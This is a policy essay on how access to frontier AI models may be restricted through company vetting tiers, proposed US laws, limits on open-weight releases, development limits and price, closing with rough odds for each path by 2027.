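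Leicht's May essay *Cut Off* described a sequence in which defenders would get a new model first, then customers the developer trusts, and everyone else perhaps only when the model was no longer the best. Leicht thought the US government was already tempted to make this a general rule. Events in June fit his account for a few weeks. The last step has not happened, since in early December anyone could buy Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra, the two strongest models on the market.

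Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures and a former adviser to Trump, guessed in July that the administration would eventually see no need to ban Chinese open-weight models, because agencies could create enough legal doubt to scare regulated companies away (The AI Daily Brief, *The Fight Over Which AI Models You Can Use*, 2026). Some of this was already happening, as several agencies had blocked Chinese AI. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, instead quotes a prediction that a ban on open-weight models will come "before too long", though it gives no date that would allow it to be tested.

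Forecasts about access also have to allow for models improving while policy is being made. Congress does not pass laws faster when AI progress speeds up, so a policy that takes two years to take effect will probably apply to more capable models than its designers had in mind.

### Coalitions and public opinion

On his first day back in office in 2025, Trump rescinded his predecessor's order on AI safety. Fifteen months later, the White House was preparing to vet new models. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* attributes this reversal mainly to models that find software flaws. The change divided Trump's allies in the technology industry. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, warned that the country would abandon its "pro-innovation" strategy "at our peril". Investors complained at least as much about unpredictability as about control. Mark Pincus, who has invested in both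 OpenAI and Anthropic, told Axios that he supports clear regulation but that it is hard to build when the rules keep changing.

The dispute over Chinese open-weight models produced different alliances. In July the commentator Philippe Lemoine, whom The AI Daily Brief cites, saw advocates of competition on one side and, on the other, industry lobbyists, people worried about China, and people who fear that AI will escape human control. The second group may not stay together, because its members want the same restrictions for unrelated reasons. For example, a safety agreement with Beijing would please those who fear loss of control but would not help a company that wants less competition.

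Democrats, who take control of Congress in January, agree that AI needs regulation but disagree on how much. Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent who usually votes with them, wants to ban superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses human abilities. Others would be satisfied with audits and a power to block dangerous models.

*Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) compares five national polls from 2026, in which between 55% and 77% of respondents said that AI was moving too fast or should slow down. Much of that range probably comes from wording, as people seem more willing to support a halt with a condition attached than an open-ended one. In mid-September, CBS News and YouGov asked what AI companies should do about the speed of development, and 12% of people said stop and 43% said slow down. About a week later, Quinnipiac University asked whether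 companies should stop or slow down "until their safety can be evaluated", and 30% said stop and 47% said slow down.

Republicans are less worried than Democrats, but in three of the four polls that give results by party, more than half of Republicans said AI was moving too fast. Trump's main argument against a slowdown is competition with China, but in a poll by AP-NORC, a research centre, slightly under half of adults said competing with China was very or extremely important for the government. About 80% said the same about keeping AI under human control, according to Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*.

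These polls measure opinion on the pace of development, not on who should be allowed to use a model. Someone who wants companies to slow down might want everyone to have access to existing models, or might want strict checks on users. The polls therefore help politicians who want to limit what companies build, but provide little evidence of public opinion on vetting. A useful poll on access would include separate questions on identity checks, foreign customers and downloadable weights, because people may well accept one and reject another.

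### Company tiers become routine

On the first path, Anthropic and OpenAI keep their current access tiers and other developers adopt similar ones. This needs no new law, and it lets a company earn money from a dangerous model without giving every user access to all of its abilities.

The companies support this arrangement, and so do many of the security teams they approve. The Stimson Center opposes it and would rather spend the effort on making computer systems harder to attack. Aaron Levie, chief executive of the software company Box, also opposes it, arguing that gatekeeping won't work at scale. Small firms and independent researchers also have reason to object if they can't qualify.

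So far the signs favour this path. Anthropic has moved from inviting users to taking applications, and OpenAI uses tiered access even for models whose cyber ability it rates Critical.

If open-weight models caught up very quickly, access tiers would be pointless, at least for the skills those models had matched. A serious attack by an approved user could discredit the vetting, although companies would probably tighten it rather than abandon it. Tiers could also disappear if filters became so accurate that almost no legitimate user needed an exception.

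The other danger to this path is that companies stop selling access to their best models at all. *Model access for third parties*, an essay on how outsiders could lose access to the best models, ranks this as the most serious possibility, ahead of long delays before release and safeguards that bind only outsiders. Vetting programmes deal with the last of these. For now, companies need customers' money to pay for their data centres, and investors are more likely to believe in a model that people are buying. These reasons for releasing models would weaken if a company could earn more by using its best model itself than by selling access to it.

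### Statutes replace informal approval

On the second path, Congress passes a law to replace officials' private requests. In 2026, lawmakers published or introduced three serious bills on frontier models, as well as a much stricter one from Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the first three, all of which would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department.

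| | FRONTIER Act, revised | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act, draft | Sanders-Casar bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who checks models | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies | A new federal agency |
| Power over release | Officials can block dangerous models | No release without approval | Officials can block dangerous models | Advanced development stops until the agency has rules |
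| Limits on development | None | None | Possible limits on the pace of progress | Permanent ban on superintelligence |
| Main sponsors | Trahan (Democrat) | Schiff (Democrat) | Beyer and Jacobs (Democrats), Maloy (Republican) | Sanders (independent), Casar (Democrat) |

The MONITOR Act is the clearest example of licensing. Hashim and colleagues think it would in effect formalize the Trump administration's current approach. That may be what appeals most to companies, which already have to consult officials but can't read the rules.

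Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, proposed a five-step plan in September that includes certification of new models, criminal penalties for companies and a new federal agency, according to Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*. The choice between a new agency and the Commerce Department matters because the commerce secretary sent Anthropic the export letter in June, and people who thought that letter an abuse of power would want a regulator that the president controls less directly. A new agency would meet that aim only if Congress gave its leaders some protection from dismissal, and it would take longer to set up. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has suggested another arrangement, modelled on FINRA, a private body that polices American stockbrokers under government supervision.

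OpenAI supports a federal law, and in September its head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, asked Congress to prefer "meaningful action over policy perfection". The company also has an interest in which law Congress passes. Its June proposal would have turned recent and pending state laws into a national framework (Khan, *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, 2026). Those laws mostly require disclosure, and the ones in California, New York and Illinois rely on transparency, safety plans and incident reports (AEI, *Regulating the Frontier*, 2026).

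State legislation so far suggests that a modest law has the best chance of passing. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which covers events up to June 2026, finds that the strictest state bills failed, while those close to what companies already did became law. The Hugging Face break-in and similar incidents happened later, so legislators may now accept stricter laws than this record suggests. Congress could still pass a law on audits and reporting that gives officials no say over model releases.

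In September, Senators Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, and Ted Cruz and John Thune, both Republicans, were working on a draft bill that would have required developers to take reasonable steps against catastrophic harm and let the government block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). The talks had stalled by the end of the month. Cruz said that there was no agreement and that a committee could not take up a bill until after the election (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*).

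One obstacle to any federal law is disagreement over preemption, which is when a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. Companies want preemption so they don't have to follow fifty sets of rules. Many activists on the left and right want to keep strong state laws, and Texas Republican Chip Roy called preemption a "non-starter", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. The Senate draft would have overridden state laws, but none of the three December bills would override stronger state laws. This makes the December bills easier for many Democrats to support but gives the industry less reason to support them.

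Democratic control of Congress will not be enough to pass a law, because most bills need 60 of the 100 votes in the Senate and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers. Trump prefers voluntary promises, though Swenson (2026), in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, reports that he has expressed some openness to further guardrails. His alternative is the accord that six companies signed in September. On 3 December they agreed to hire outside safety auditors by the end of the month and to meet January deadlines for control standards and board reviews, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. Faisal (2026), in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*, notes that they face no penalty for missing the December deadline. The case for a law will weaken if the audits go well and strengthen if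 a company ignores the deadline without consequences.

A law might also come too late for the models that prompted it. Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect 18 months after it passed, although the commerce secretary could issue emergency orders almost at once. If downloadable models continued to trail closed ones by four to seven months, they would match the closed models available on the day the bill passed 11 to 14 months before most of the law applied. The new regulator would also need experienced staff. The obvious place to find them is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, whose director left in July after three months in the job.

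### Open-weight releases stop short of the frontier

Open-weight models are already a few months behind the best closed ones, mostly because their developers have less computing power. On the third path, the gap becomes deliberate, as developers keep their best models closed and publish weaker or older ones, either to make money or because a government tells them to.

Companies have a commercial reason to withhold their best models, because it is hard to charge for a model they also give away, and the next one costs more to train. The investor Haseeb Qureshi argues that nobody can keep giving away frontier weights without state support. The AI researcher Yann LeCun objects that companies have long given away valuable software such as Linux. The comparison is weaker than it seems, because thousands of contributors can improve Linux a little at a time, while someone has to pay for a whole training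 run before there are any weights to publish.

People worried about misuse support this path, as do some who worry about China. Sacks, Nvidia and most of the industry oppose an official ban. Hedlin also opposes one, because it would leave the world's open-weight models to China. He proposes that the US government instead promise tens of billions of dollars to American developers whose open-weight models meet set standards of performance and safety. He also suggests that closed developers sell the right to train open models on their outputs. If Congress funded something like this, American developers would have much less commercial reason to hold back their weights.

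The signs are mixed. Meta publishes one of its models but keeps its best one private, and China's draft export controls would let officials stop releases they now allow. But strong Chinese releases continued through the autumn. In July China's leader, Xi Jinping, called for open source and openness in AI, and many took this as a promise. Webster points out that in the same speech Xi also called for security and "controllability", and closed by urging better measures against loss of control. Beijing has apparently not decided how to balance openness and control.

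This path is fragile because a single developer can end it by releasing its best model. Suppose five companies can each build a strong open-weight model, and each has a 70% chance of holding its best work back. If they decide independently, the chance that all five hold back is only about 17% (0.7^5). But their decisions may not be independent, since Beijing could order every Chinese company to hold back at once. Such an order would do more to bring this path about than separate business decisions would.

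If Chinese developers lost users, a company in France or the Gulf could gain them by publishing a strong model, perhaps with government money.

### Limits move from users to development

The rules discussed so far mostly decide who may use an existing model. On the fourth path, governments or courts limit what companies may build or how fast. The Sanders-Casar bill would do this most directly. It would also create a cabinet-level agency to regulate advanced AI, according to MeriTalk.

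Much would depend on the bill's definition of superintelligence. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary by Sanders and Casar, applies the term to any system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that people could easily modify to do so. Read literally, this definition might include models on sale in December 2026. A court would have to decide how broad the range must be, and companies would dispute the wording.

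The SAFE AI Act avoids this problem by limiting the speed of development instead of forbidding a level of capability. The regulator could make a company set and keep to limits on how fast its models' capabilities grow, or on the resources it puts into developing them. It could also require human oversight of research, which in Hashim and colleagues' reading would let it ban fully automated AI research. But progress is hard to measure. Evaluators already disagree by months about how capable a finished model is, and a company could dispute almost any measure of its rate of progress. A limit on computing power would be easier to check, but better training methods would gradually weaken it.

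Other proposals are narrower. The bipartisan AI Kill Switch Act would require developers to keep the ability to shut their systems down and would let the homeland security secretary order a slowdown or shutdown (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch*, 2026). Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez have proposed a moratorium on new AI data centres, which Noor describes as a way to buy time for federal rules (*Bernie Sanders and AOC introduce bill to pause building of new datacenters*). It would not affect existing data centres.

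Support for limits on AI development comes partly from inside the industry. In July, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies, including some chief executives, asked the US government to support international work on ways to pace automated AI development, according to the office of Rep. Whitesides. They asked for the means to slow development but did not call for an immediate slowdown. Trump rejects a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI, wins".

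A court could act without Congress. On 12 November, Public Citizen and three other nonprofits filed a lawsuit in San Francisco against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business, asking a judge to stop them from developing or deploying new frontier models. The complaint relies on California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets people sue over unlawful or unfair business practices, and quotes the companies' executives warning of catastrophe. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) reports that the practices the complaint calls unlawful include AI systems that improve themselves and the development of superintelligence.

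The suit will probably not freeze development. Under that law, private plaintiffs must show that they lost money or property because of the practice, although California's supreme court accepted in 2023 that resources an organisation diverts to respond to a threat to its mission can count as such a loss. A judge would also hesitate to halt a large industry while Congress is debating the same question, and the companies would appeal at once. The suit could still matter if it lasts long enough for the plaintiffs to obtain internal documents, which might show how seriously executives took their own warnings.

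A limit on development could also weaken limits on access, which its supporters may not want. If American companies stopped improving their closed models while Chinese developers kept improving their open-weight ones, the open-weight models would reach the American level, perhaps within a year. Access tiers would then restrict little that was not freely available elsewhere. A pause meant to keep dangerous abilities out of circulation therefore has to include open-weight developers, which means it needs China's agreement. Such an agreement would probably fail if the two governments distrusted each other or if either could cheat without the other noticing.

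### Whether price could become decisive again

The strongest models need more computing power per task each year, so price could eventually exclude people who have permission to use them. Someone who wants one hard job done won't face this soon. GPT-6.2 Astra's successful attacks on a test network cost a median of $168. If the cost of running the newest model on its hardest tasks triples each year, a comparable frontier task will cost about $4,500 in three years, which is too much for most hobbyists but modest for a company.

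High prices will not keep dangerous abilities from criminals for long, because the price of any given ability falls over time. If it falls fivefold each year, the $168 attack will cost about $34 by the end of 2027.

Price matters more to those who want to run many copies of a model at once, and there may be too few chips to meet their demand. Moonshot stopped accepting new subscribers within days of releasing Kimi K3 because its computers were near capacity. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations took this as evidence that American export controls limit how much Chinese companies can serve their models, even if the controls have not stopped them from training those models.

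A developer also has to choose between selling computing power and using it for its own research. As its models become better researchers, its own research becomes a more valuable use, and the developer may charge outsiders more or serve fewer of them. High prices could then exclude outsiders almost as effectively as refusing them access. Price is most likely to limit who can compete with the leading companies, while use of an unfiltered model continues to depend on permission.

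### Which paths are most likely

Several of these paths can occur together. A statute could adopt the companies' tiers and add published criteria and a right of appeal. Tiers become more valuable if open-weight releases stop short of the frontier, because applicants have no substitute. A statute that covers only closed models would make tiers less valuable, because open-weight models would become more attractive to anyone who dislikes the checks. Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton School, said in July that governments would soon have to resolve the conflict between growing approval for closed models and none for open ones.

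Nobody can calculate the odds of each possible outcome, but rough numerical estimates for a specific event are easier to check later than a phrase like "before too long".

| Path | Event by the end of 2027 | Rough odds |
|---|---|---|
| Company tiers | Anthropic and OpenAI both still reserve less restricted versions of strong models for approved users | 85% |
| Open weights stop short | The best open-weight model is at least a year behind the best public closed one in cybersecurity | 30% |
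| Statutes | A US federal law lets officials block a model's release | 20% |
| Limits on development | A US law or court order in force limits how fast companies may develop models | 5% |

Company tiers are the most likely outcome because they already exist and suit the companies that run them. Open-weight releases falling behind is slightly more likely than a federal law with the power to block releases. Business decisions alone, or one decision in Beijing, could cause open-weight releases to fall behind, whereas a law needs Congress and probably Trump's approval. That order could change over a longer period, since a new president takes office in January 2029 and such a law is probably more likely than not by the end of that year. Limits on development are the least likely because they face every obstacle that a licensing law faces and work poorly without China.

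A serious attack that investigators traced to an open-weight model would make both a federal law and restrictions on open-weight releases more likely, particularly if it harmed people in China as well as the United States. If Beijing ended automatic licences for open-source releases, open-weight models would more likely than not remain less capable than frontier models. A biological disaster or near-disaster would raise the chance of limits on development the most, because a software update could not repair the damage. Access tiers could become less useful even without an attack or disaster. If an open-weight model completed a test like AISI's Zero Energy soon after the Astra models did, companies would have little reason to vet people before giving them access to that skill.
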